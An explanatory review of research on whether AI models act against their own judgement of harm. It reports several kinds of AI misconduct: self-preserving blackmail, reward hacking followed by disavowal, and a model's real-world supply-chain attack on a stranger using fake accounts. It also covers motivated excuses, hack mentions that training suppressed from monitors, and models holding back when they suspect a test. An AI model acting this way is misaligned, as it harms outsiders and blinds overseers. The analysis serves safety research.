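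Recent work on introspection gives further reasons for doubt. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) argue that one model's description of the process behind its own "creative" writing is not a valid example of introspection. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues object that many tests can't distinguish self-knowledge from general knowledge about the world, or from a model simulating its own replies in text.

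Song, Lederman and colleagues propose a stricter standard in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. A model introspects only if it learns about its internal states by a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. In their experiments, models reasoned about their own temperature, a setting that controls how random their word choices are. The models could seem to introspect by a looser definition but fail this one.

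By that standard, the GPT-4.1 self-ratings don't yet count as introspection. An outsider who read a few of the trivia model's replies could also work out that it was misaligned, and the study did not compare the model's self-ratings with an outsider's judgment. The ratings may still be useful as a warning sign, even if they don't come from introspection.

Recognizing harm doesn't require introspection. A model could correctly judge whether an answer is harmful and still be wrong about whether it tends to give harmful answers itself.

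### Can misaligned models still label harmful answers?

Weckauff and colleagues also had each of their six models rate answers from the others on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (severely harmful), then compared the ratings with those of a separate judge. All six rated harmless answers too high and harmful ones too low. The model trained on risky financial advice often gave about a 3 to answers the judge had rated 1.

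This looks like a damaged sense of harm, and it would fit a malicious character who finds harmful advice normal. But it could also be regression to the mean, since any unsure rater who stays near the middle of the scale will make these errors. Suppose a rater halves the distance between each answer's true score and 3, so that a 1 becomes a 2 and a 5 becomes a 4. Its ratings are biased in the same way as the models', but it still ranks the answers perfectly, so its AUROC would be 1. The test also can't show whether the original Qwen would have done better, because all the raters were fine-tuned models.

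Another of the team's experiments gives better evidence that some recognition survives, although they designed it to study self-knowledge. They paired each model's own reply with a reply of opposite harmfulness from the original Qwen, and asked the model which it would be more likely to give.

The insecure-code model identified its own reply 97% of the time when that reply was harmless, but only 14% of the time when it was harmful. It usually picked the harmless reply, whether or not it had written it. The financial model identified its own reply 99% of the time when that reply was harmful, but did no better than chance when it was harmless. Neither model was good at recognizing its own work, but to choose so consistently, both had to distinguish harmful replies from harmless ones, or at least blunt replies from balanced ones. Tone may explain part of the result, because the harmful alternatives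 came from a prompt that asked for a blunt style.

A model's honesty direction can still work after fine-tuning makes the model misaligned. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Steering with an honesty direction from the original aligned model lowered the rate to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the method. It also raised the model's score on an honesty test from 46.2% to above the original model's 56.3%. These results show that fine-tuning did not erase the honesty direction. They don't support the paper's conclusion that fine-tuning did not rotate it, because a direction can still work after a considerable rotation.

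### Getting worse while still representing the truth

The most surprising evidence concerns truth rather than harm. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on false but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. They sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness. In the trivia set, a mild error puts the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and an extreme one has it floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

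Models fine-tuned on more severely wrong answers became more misaligned on unrelated questions. In mathematics, the rate of misalignment rose from 4% with the mildest errors to over 60% with the most extreme. The fine-tuned models wrote wrong answers, but when they had to choose between options, they still gave the true ones a higher probability.

The team then taught separate copies of the model one false claim each about 12 recent events. All the copies learned to state the false claim. To see how far each still represented the truth, the researchers used a probe for truthfulness and computed

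surviving belief = (mean score of true statements − mean score of false statements) / s

where *s* is the spread of the probe's scores on unrelated prompts. A high value means that the true version still looks truer inside the model than the claim it now makes. Across the 12 copies, surviving belief had a correlation of 0.96 with misalignment on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. The models that behaved worst were mostly those that had kept the most knowledge of the truth.

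The effect of fine-tuning also depended on how the researchers generated the training answers. In one version, they told the model to assert the claim and never admit that it was false. In the other, they described a world in which the claim was true. They removed these instructions before fine-tuning. The second version caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 claims, and the model came to represent the claim as true more often.

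These results fit the persona account. A model that states something it represents as false is acting like a liar, and a liar probably has other vices, whereas a model that has come to represent the claim as true is only mistaken. But there were only 12 claims, and the ones that resist overwriting may differ from the rest in other ways. The measures also sometimes disagree. In the first experiment, fine-tuning made the wrong answers harder for a probe to tell from true ones, even though the model's multiple-choice probabilities still favored the truth.

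Nobody has run the same experiment on harm, measuring how well each model still recognizes it and relating that to how badly the model behaves. If harm works like truth, a model would become malicious partly because it recognizes that its training examples are bad, and a model that couldn't recognize the flaw in insecure code would learn only to write poor code. Betley and colleagues found almost no emergent misalignment in weaker models, which fits this prediction, but weaker models differ from stronger ones in many other ways.

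### Equal refusals after different training

Models can also keep traces of harmful training after they have learned to refuse. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DANGERLENS* with pairs of Qwen1.5 models at 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. They used 1,000 prompts, each with a safe and a harmful reply. They trained one model in each pair only on the safe replies, and the other on the harmful replies first and then on the same safe replies. They repeated this three times at each size.

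Both kinds of model helped with fewer than 0.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, so a refusal test could not distinguish them. The researchers then trained both on harmful replies. For the smallest models, 200 examples raised compliance from 0.4% to 25.4% in the previously exposed models and from 0.2% to 18.5% in the others. The exposed models' compliance therefore rose by 6.7 percentage points more.

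| Parameters | Compliance after 200 examples, safe training only | Compliance after 200 examples, exposed earlier | Extra rise after 200 | Extra rise after 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 18.5% | 25.4% | 6.7 points | 2.7 points |
| 4 billion | 32.9% | 44.8% | 12.1 points | 0.5 points |
| 7 billion | 43.3% | 47.3% | 4.1 points | 5.7 points |

The exposed models relapsed faster at first. The gap was large in the 4-billion-parameter models but had vanished by 800 examples. In the largest models it was smaller than the variation between repeated runs, though it stayed positive throughout. If a disposition to avoid harm has to be stable, two models that refuse equally often can still differ in that disposition.

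The team also examined the models' hidden states before the relapse, while the models were still refusing. They converted each state into a list of the 20 words it made most likely, much as Zhou, Yu and colleagues did with Llama 2. A language model that was given only the request and one word at a time then classified what each word expressed. The team counted words for harmful goals or means toward the main score and kept separate counts of words for recognizing a danger or preventing it.

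The exposed models' lists contained only slightly more words for harmful goals and means. The average difference was about 0.07 words per list in the smallest and largest models and 0.11 in the middle one, or roughly one extra word in every ten to fifteen lists. At each size, the exposed models had more of these words for most of the eight types of harm. When the researchers used the simplest method of converting hidden states into words, the difference disappeared in the smallest models and shrank in the others.

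Knowing about a harm is also hard to distinguish here from being ready to commit it. One refusing model's list contained "phishing", which the judge counted as a means of deception. But a model that recognizes a phishing request and is about to decline it might well have the same word in its list. Human reviewers confirmed that the listed words were relevant to the requests, but did not check whether the judge had sorted them correctly into means and warnings.

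The relapse may also have a more ordinary cause. All the training stages used the same 1,000 prompts, so the exposed models had already learned the harmful replies once and may have relearned them faster, as people do with old material. The experiment had no comparison group that first trained on 1,000 harmless replies. The models were also small, dated from 2024, and received only one pass through 1,000 examples as safety training, so the size of the gaps is weak evidence of what would remain in a current commercial model after much longer alignment training.

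## Do models act against their own judgment of harm?

The misaligned models in the fine-tuning experiments were trained on bad examples, but ordinary commercial models also sometimes do harmful things during tasks that were not meant to be harmful. Some of them classify the same act as wrong when asked about it.

There are three ways to explain such an act. The agent may have missed the harm, as the office agents often did when the crucial fact was in an earlier email. It may have recognized that the act would normally be harmful but concluded that this case was unreal or permitted. Or it may have recognized the harm and acted anyway, as the philosophers' amoralist would. The explanations predict different results when someone questions or corrects the agent:

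| Explanation | Asked about the act during the task | Told the relevant facts |
|---|---|---|
| It missed the harm | Calls the act harmless | Stops |
| It thought the case unreal or permitted | Says the act would be wrong elsewhere but is fine here | Stops, if it accepts the facts |
| It acted anyway | Calls the act harmful | Continues |

Asking an agent about harm is less informative than correcting it and watching what it does next, because the question may draw its attention to something that played no part in the task. Few studies have tried correcting the agent.

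### Cheating that models disown

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives models programming and research tasks with automatic scoring. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or tampering with the task setup, which researchers call reward hacking. The models knew that users didn't want this and disavowed cheating when asked. After OpenAI's o3 had cheated, METR asked it ten times whether its approach matched the user's intentions, and it said no every time.

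METR concluded that the models understood what users wanted but seemed not to share their goals. The models' answers don't quite support this, since a model might consider the user's wishes only when someone brings them up. If so, mentioning them in advance should stop the cheating. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* compared o3 with four other models on scenarios adapted from METR and others. It found that o3 cheated by far the most, often after being told not to.

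The pattern has continued in METR's newer tests. According to Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, an Anthropic agent cheated after being told not to, and an internal OpenAI model ignored an instruction to use particular software, then inserted code to erase the evidence. Erasing evidence is a better sign of recognition than a later confession, because it happens during the task and has little purpose unless someone might object. But these models recognized that they were disobeying, and gaming a test hurts almost nobody, so evidence about harm has to come from cases with higher stakes.

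### Noting the problem and going ahead

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in fictional companies. Each model had a harmless business goal, access to sensitive information and permission to send emails on its own. It then faced replacement by a newer version, or a change in the company's direction that conflicted with its goal. In one scenario, the company's emails revealed that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair.

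Models from every developer acted against the company in at least some cases when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in 96% of runs of one version of the scenario. Models often noted in their written reasoning that blackmail was unethical, though no researcher had asked them about it, and then sent the email.

The models might still have thought the scenario was staged, as it was. Anthropic checked this by asking Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of the runs where it said it was being tested. If it blackmailed because it thought nobody would get hurt, it should have done so more often when it said it was being tested. But the model sorted the runs itself, and whatever led it to call a run real may also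 have made blackmail more likely.

A comparable case has since happened outside a test. Anthropic describes an agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used plotting library. After a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision.

Pressure to hit a target is part of most jobs, while threats of replacement are unusual. Li (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, tested 12 models in 40 simulated workplaces. Each scenario had two versions, one that directly ordered the agent to achieve an outcome and one that only pressured it with a performance target. In a hypothetical example, an agent responsible for on-time deliveries might be ordered to make the figures reach 98%, or might only be told that its rating depends on them. An agent that falsifies the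 records in the first version could be treating the order as permission. That excuse is much weaker in the second version, because the agent came up with the idea of breaking the rules itself.

Violation rates ranged from 0.0% to 62.8%, and most of the models broke ethical, legal or safety constraints at least 25% of the time. In a separate evaluation afterward, models judged their own actions of this kind to be unethical. These judgments, like o3's, are limited because they came after the act. But the 0.0% rate of one model shows that the tasks did not force models to break the constraints.

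### A refusal that disappears before the answer

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, which lets researchers see when a model shifts from refusing to complying. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a probe to measure, at each token, how strongly such models were heading toward a refusal. On many harmful requests, the signal stayed high during the written thinking, then dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer, and the model complied.

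A small set of attention heads suppressed refusal, and disabling about 3% of the heads reduced successful attacks to below 10%. Goel and colleagues saw something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where attention heads kept the model from using an answer it had. The drop in the refusal signal is hard to explain if the model missed the harm, since such a model should show little sign of refusing at any point. However, the probe measures refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found that this signal can fall under some jailbreaks while the harmfulness signal stays strong.

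### What Claude Mythos 5 did to a stranger

The most serious case comes from July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a standard cybersecurity exercise that required them to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and that the safeguards Anthropic adds to its general-release models were off. In nine of 43 runs, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations. Across all the models it tested, AISI found 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

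In the worst run, Mythos 5 targeted a stranger who maintained a small open-source project. It had found the project by searching GitHub for words that matched the theme of the exercise. It submitted a malicious change to the project's code, created several fake accounts to press the maintainer to approve it, and tried to manipulate other people's AI coding assistants. The maintainer did not accept the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The Record quotes AISI as admitting that its own design choices had enabled the behavior "to some degree."

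Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas" throughout, as if the designers of the exercise had made them up. If that wording reflected what it believed, it thought the case was unreal.

### Telling the model that its target is real

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether that belief led to the attack. When a task gets too long for a model to process at once, software replaces the earlier steps with a summary, and the model continues from there. The AISI team took the summary from just before the malicious submission and replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones. They then made as many as 16 further edits. Some suggested that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person, some described the project as out of scope, and one stated explicitly that the attack would have consequences for real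 people.

Starting from each edited summary, the team either let the model continue the task, with another model generating the results of its actions, or stopped to ask it about the maintainer. They ran the task 25 times at each of nine levels of editing, from none to all 16.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. The edits did not change how often it attacked, and with all 16 in place, it continued in every run. If it had attacked because of a mistaken belief, correcting that belief should have made the attacks less frequent.

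The team then added a section to the summary that told the model not to attack, and it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. AISI is understandably worried about those three, but the one explicit prohibition still worked much better than 16 clarifications, which included statements that real people would suffer and that the attack would not even help with the exercise. Mythos 5 seems to have been far more disposed to obey a clear order than to avoid a harm it could describe.

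These results call for some caution. The edited summary still listed the malicious change as a next step, so the model was following a plan that its own notes contradicted. The team also counted preparing an attack as continuing it. The models' answers depended on the question too. When the team asked seven models whether an attack would hurt a real person, six answered yes in situations where they often attacked. When the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three (Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5) showed a clear gap between answer and action. A question about harm may therefore prompt a judgment that the model would not otherwise have made.

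### Excuses that all point the same way

Mythos 5 also reasoned badly about whether the maintainer was real, and did so in one direction. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid, such as these:

- The project contained a file of instructions for Claude, so the maintainer must be a planted AI agent. This appeared in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, although a human programmer who uses Claude would have the same file.
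- The dates said 2026, so the environment must be artificial. Mythos 5 came out in June 2026.
- A genuine exercise would never authorize an attack on an outsider, so this person could not be an outsider.

The last argument is the most revealing because recognizing the harm became part of the model's excuse instead of restraining it. The model started from the correct premise that attacking an uninvolved person is wrong, and concluded from it that the person must be involved.

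Every invalid argument the team found favored the view that the maintainer was simulated. Less capable Claude models made fewer of these arguments, so a lack of ability can't explain them. Mythos 5 also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as its attack went on. Another model reviewed what Mythos 5 had learned during that time and judged that in 18 of 25 runs the new evidence suggested the maintainer was real, while in only one it suggested the maintainer was simulated.

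AISI calls this motivated reasoning, in which a model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue the task. It suspects that training encouraged such conclusions by rewarding models for finishing tasks, but says its evidence is indirect. Motivated reasoning makes it hard to tell whether a model believes a case is unreal or is acting against its own judgment of harm. The model says that nobody is real, but it seems to say so because it already plans to attack, and it keeps the plan when the claim is refuted.

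Models sometimes attacked without giving any excuse. In the replays of the incident, they explicitly considered harm to real people or systems in only 11–57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. In the rest, they may never have considered the harm, even though they would have acknowledged it if asked. Inattention probably explains some of these attacks.

### Which explanation fits Mythos 5?

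The explanation that the model simply failed to recognize the harm fits the evidence worst, because the model continued even when its notes explicitly described the harm. The explanation that Mythos 5 thought the case was unreal fits what it wrote during the original incident, but not what it did after the corrections. The replays best fit the explanation that the model recognized the harm and acted anyway, although it often had an excuse.

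In its general assessment of Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. Its analyses of the model's internals indicated that Mythos 5 "is aware that these actions are transgressive while it engages in them." Unlike answers to AISI's questions, this evidence comes from the model's internals during the act, so it avoids the objection that the question created the judgment. However, the finding concerns reckless actions in general, and a model could represent an action as breaking a rule without representing anyone as getting hurt.

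The two organizations agree on much of the diagnosis. Anthropic found a similar bias toward treating targets as simulated when it analyzed other incidents in its own cybersecurity tests. It also judged the GitHub attack harshly, calling the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test*, 2026). AISI puts more emphasis on the inconsistency between the model's answers and its actions. It suggests that Anthropic's alignment training may have carried over well to direct questions but less well to long, difficult tasks. If so, the model has learned to give the right verdict when asked, but that verdict doesn't control what it does during such tasks.

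According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether the Claude models that came after Mythos 5 behave better because of improved training or because the models can tell that someone is evaluating them.

### When a model stops mentioning what it does

Much of this evidence depends on what models write in their reasoning, and training can change what they write without improving their conduct. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, pointed out a passage on this in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analyzed a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the penalty for reward hacking also applied to the model's written reasoning.

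Over the run, the model's use of words associated with hacking fell by 61%, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of its hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking at about the same rate throughout, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

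The number of hacks that the model discussed openly appears to have fallen by much less than 61%. If the signs of hacking track the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start become 126 at the end. The hacks it doesn't mention then rise from about 11 to 46, while those it mentions fall only from about 89 to 80. The model also used fewer telltale words when it did mention a hack.

A monitor that searched for those words would have reported a large improvement. The result also makes the attacks in which models never mentioned harm harder to interpret. The models may have missed the harm, or training may have discouraged them from writing about it. Motivated reasoning is a different problem for monitors, because the model discusses its action but describes it as harmless. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in one of Anthropic's incidents, the company's monitor would probably have missed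 the behavior because the model's invalid reasoning justified it.

### Do newer models do better?

The models in the 2025 studies are several generations old, so their exact rates are weak evidence about current systems. AISI's results from October 2026 are more recent. Besides replaying the incident, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 new simulated exercises. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason the models gave when they held back.

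| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
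| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Of the two models at 0%, Opus 5.5 is the more reassuring. It held back mainly because an attack would be wrong or outside its task, whereas GPT-5.5 mainly expected the attack to fail. A more capable model that reasoned like GPT-5.5 might attack often, and OpenAI's models did behave worse as they became more capable. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than its predecessors. In 89% of runs, Astra correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might behave differently on a real network. Its attacks still went beyond what its instructions allowed.

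Claude models released after Mythos 5 look much better, though the size of the improvement depends on the test. In the new exercises, Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in only one run in 300 (0.3%). But when AISI placed it in the middle of the original incident, with an attack already under way, it often continued, even though it said when asked that this would harm a real person. Anthropic's simulations also suggest a smaller improvement. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. It may be easier to train a model not to start an attack than to train it to abandon one.

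The newer Claude models also suspected that they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised this possibility in 2% of its runs. In the replays, such suspicions generally led models not to attack. AISI thinks this may explain part of Opus 5.5's clean record, but says it can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment. Anthropic favors better training as the explanation. Both explanations may be right, since training that makes a model more careful could also make it more alert to being watched. But if a model holds back because it suspects a test, that doesn't show it would hold back for the maintainer's sake.

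## Does teaching a model more about harm make it avoid harm?

Claude Mythos 5 continued its attack even after AISI edited its notes to say that real people would suffer. But telling a model about a harm in the middle of a task doesn't change the weights that produce its behavior, as training does. A model may also need to recognize harm to avoid it, even if recognizing it isn't enough.

### Selective avoidance requires recognition

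A model that can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones can't refuse only the harmful ones. It can refuse all requests, none of them, or some at random.

Partial recognition forces a compromise. Suppose a model scores every request for harm, the scores of each class follow a bell curve of the same width, and the two averages lie *d* widths apart. If the model refuses the 90% of harmful requests that score highest, it must also refuse this share of harmless ones:

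false refusals = Φ(1.28 − d)

where Φ(x) is again the share of a standard bell curve below x. When *d* is 1, the model refuses 61% of harmless requests. When *d* is 3, it refuses 4%. Better recognition therefore lets a model be careful and still be useful, though nothing in the formula makes it refuse in the first place.

Recognition here means a difference in the hidden states that the model uses, whether or not it can report that difference when asked. A model also doesn't need to recognize harms it can't cause in order to avoid them. A model with no knowledge of chemistry can't explain how to make a nerve agent, even if it wouldn't refuse the request.

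### Learning from toxic text

Developers often filter toxic text out of pretraining data so that the model won't imitate it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether this filtering makes toxicity harder to suppress later.

They started from the fact that a model represents more features than it has numbers in a hidden state, so the features' directions must overlap. They defined the entanglement of a feature *i* as its largest overlap with any other feature:

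Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i

where each v is a direction of length 1. If toxicity has an entanglement of 0.8, then moving a hidden state 5 units along the toxicity direction also moves it 4 units along some unrelated direction, which can damage the model's other abilities. In a tiny network with 12 features and only four numbers per hidden state, a feature that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the others. Its entanglement fell as the team added examples of it.

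The team then trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on the same clean web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive content. These posts made up between 0% and 25% of the data. Probes for toxicity were only about one percentage point more accurate on average in the 25% version than in the clean one. But the 25% version also had more attention heads in which probes were highly accurate, which matters because the team steered only the 30 best heads.

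The table compares the clean version with the 10% version, which responded best to steering. Toxicity runs from 0 to 100, and a higher loss means the model predicts ordinary web text worse.

| Treatment | Toxicity, clean | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
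| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Preference optimization | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the model that had learned more about toxicity was more toxic than the clean model, but what it had learned made later treatment more effective. Preference optimization lowered the clean model's toxicity score by 2.5 points and the other model's by 22. The benefit was much smaller with supervised fine-tuning, which left the two models at 39.3 and 37.6.

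The benefit is less clear when steering is stronger, because strong steering damaged the 4chan model more than the clean one. It is fairer to compare medium steering of the 4chan model with strong steering of the clean one, since they raise loss by about the same amount. The 4chan model was much less toxic on the prompts in the table, at 8.2 against 19.8, but slightly more toxic on a second set of prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, at 14.3 against 13.3. Without steering, jailbreaks succeeded against both models at least 80% of the time. With strong steering, they succeeded 38.5% of the time against the 4chan model and 46% against the clean one, but with only 200 prompts, that gap could be chance.

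Better recognition also can't be the only thing that affects how toxic a model's output is. The base models kept getting better at detecting toxic text as the share of 4chan data in their training rose, but above 10% the toxicity of their output after steering went back up.

### Removing knowledge and removing a concept

Work on filtering dangerous biology out of pretraining data seems to support teaching models less about harm. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing the roughly 8% of pretraining documents that contained at least two terms from a list of hazardous topics. In a milder version, a classifier checked some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones.

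The filtered models knew much less about these topics, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, whereas people can usually undo safeguards added after pretraining within several hundred steps. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool, so filtering had limited what they could do without giving them a tendency to refuse.

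These results don't conflict with the 4chan experiment, because the two filters remove different things. A model that has never read how to culture a pathogen can still learn from news and novels that releasing one kills people. With toxic language, the harm is in the words, so filtering out abuse also removes the examples a model would learn to recognize it from. Li, Chen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Shayne Longpre and others which found that filtering out toxic text made models worse at identifying it.

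A developer could therefore remove technical instructions and keep discussions of why they are dangerous, but the two are sometimes hard to separate. An agent needs information about the risks of hot water in pregnancy to recognize any problem with Mei's booking, and a model may need some virology to recognize that an innocent-sounding question about a virus is dangerous.

### Teaching a model the rules

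If recognizing harm helps a model avoid it but isn't enough, developers might have more success by teaching models how to act on what they recognize. Before late 2024, developers mostly trained models on labeled examples, from which the models had to infer the rules. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) taught models the rules directly.

OpenAI first trained a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then placed the relevant safety rules in the prompt and had the model reason about them before answering. A grader given the rules selected the good examples. OpenAI deleted the rules from the prompts in those examples and fine-tuned the model on them, so that the model had to recall the rules. Finally, OpenAI used the same grader for reinforcement learning.

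OpenAI reported that o1, a model trained this way, did better than GPT-4o at both resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless requests. Extra caution alone would have made o1 worse at answering harmless requests, so it must have been better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or at acting on the difference. But o1 also reasoned before answering, which GPT-4o did not, so the comparison can't show how much the rules contributed.

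OpenAI used the method to train all its o-series models, including o3, which cheated on METR's tasks and then disavowed cheating. The training may not have covered cheating on tests, since the example OpenAI published is about a request for help evading the police.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) compared the fine-tuning stage of deliberative alignment with a method that teaches the reasons for the rules earlier in training. They trained two Qwen models on documents discussing a set of principles and then on ordinary conversations that followed those principles. They tested the models in a version of Anthropic's fictional company scenario, where an email agent learns that it may be replaced and can leak data or endanger an employee to prevent this.

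| Model | Harmful actions, untreated | After deliberative fine-tuning | After documents and conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the conversations alone came close to this result. Deliberative fine-tuning matched it in Qwen3 when given far more training examples, and both methods brought harmful actions close to zero. The principles also directly addressed the test's subject, explaining how fear of termination can distort judgment and drawing on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The models had to apply this in a new format, as agents with tools, but their training had already covered the motive for harm that the test involved.

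### Advising people about dilemmas

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tried to reduce the same kind of misbehavior in Claude Sonnet 4. They measured it by averaging the rates at which the model blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

Researchers first trained the model on invented scenarios similar to the test, in which the assistant always declined to do the unethical thing. This helped surprisingly little. They then generated new responses with extra instructions, such as to be honest and to think carefully about its role, and deleted those instructions before training the model on the responses. In these responses the assistant still declined, but it more often discussed its ethical reasons.

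In a third set of examples, the user faces the dilemma. They could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the assistant gives advice that follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

| Training examples | Size in tokens | Misbehavior on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Declining in scenarios like the test | 30 million | 15% |
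| Declining with better ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| More examples with better reasoning | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |
| Advice without the final rewrite | – | 19% |

The advice examples matched the best result with about 1/28 of the data. Almost all of their effect depended on a final step in which Claude reread each answer alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it. Without that step, the examples barely improved the model's conduct, even though they still covered difficult dilemmas, so exposure to ethical problems is not enough.

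The models differed more outside the test. On a broader automated audit, training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehavior, while the model trained on advice did best overall. A released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed a similar pattern. Anthropic trained it on scenarios like the test, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those scenarios.

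In other experiments, the team trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. Training on a large set of these lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness.

### What do the reasons change?

Explanations might help a model recognize harm in new cases, lead it to avoid harm it already recognizes, or change the character it plays. Any of these three different changes would lower the blackmail rate.

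Better recognition probably explains some of the improvement. Before the advice training, one model wrote that using an executive's affair as leverage was "an ethical gray area" and went ahead because the stakes were high. After the training, a model called the same act "manipulative and unethical" and accepted being replaced. Both models recognized the ethical problem, but the trained model judged it to be more serious and acted differently.

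The clearest evidence for a new connection comes from an experiment in which Li, Wichers and colleagues trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences. In one set the reason was affordability, and in the other it was a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on identical conversations in which the assistant expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterward, the first copy favored cheaper options in art and transportation, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

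Llama surely knew already which things were cheap and which were American. The documents seem to have determined whether its preferences were for cheap things or American ones. Sam Marks, who advised the project, had raised the same difficulty with the thumbs-up button, where the rewards fit two different values equally well. An explanation can help the model learn the intended one.

Other results suggest that training changed the model's character. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged cancer research much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The model's ability to recognize sabotage is unlikely to depend on that name. Many of the stories that helped also had nothing to do with blackmail and showed an AI handling a hard conversation well, so the model could learn little from them about recognizing blackmail. These results fit the earlier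 finding that persona features can make a model malicious. However, the models had not fully adopted the new character, because they still gave different answers when asked what Claude believed and what they themselves believed.

Teaching a model the reasons for its rules may also make it less likely to justify harmful acts. Li, Wichers and colleagues taught models five rules, then added either the reasons for them or more detailed rules of the same total length. With only the five rules, Qwen2.5 reinterpreted its own safety policies to justify a harmful act at a rate of 20%. Adding more detailed rules reduced the rate to 12%, and adding reasons reduced it to 2%. Mythos 5 made a similar excuse when it argued that the maintainer must be simulated.

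These explanations overlap, since part of having a good character is acting on what one recognizes. To separate them, researchers could ask models whether blackmail is wrong, and measure how often they commit it, both before and after the training. If the models already judged blackmail correctly and only their conduct changed, better recognition could not be the cause.

### Why the lessons sometimes stay narrow

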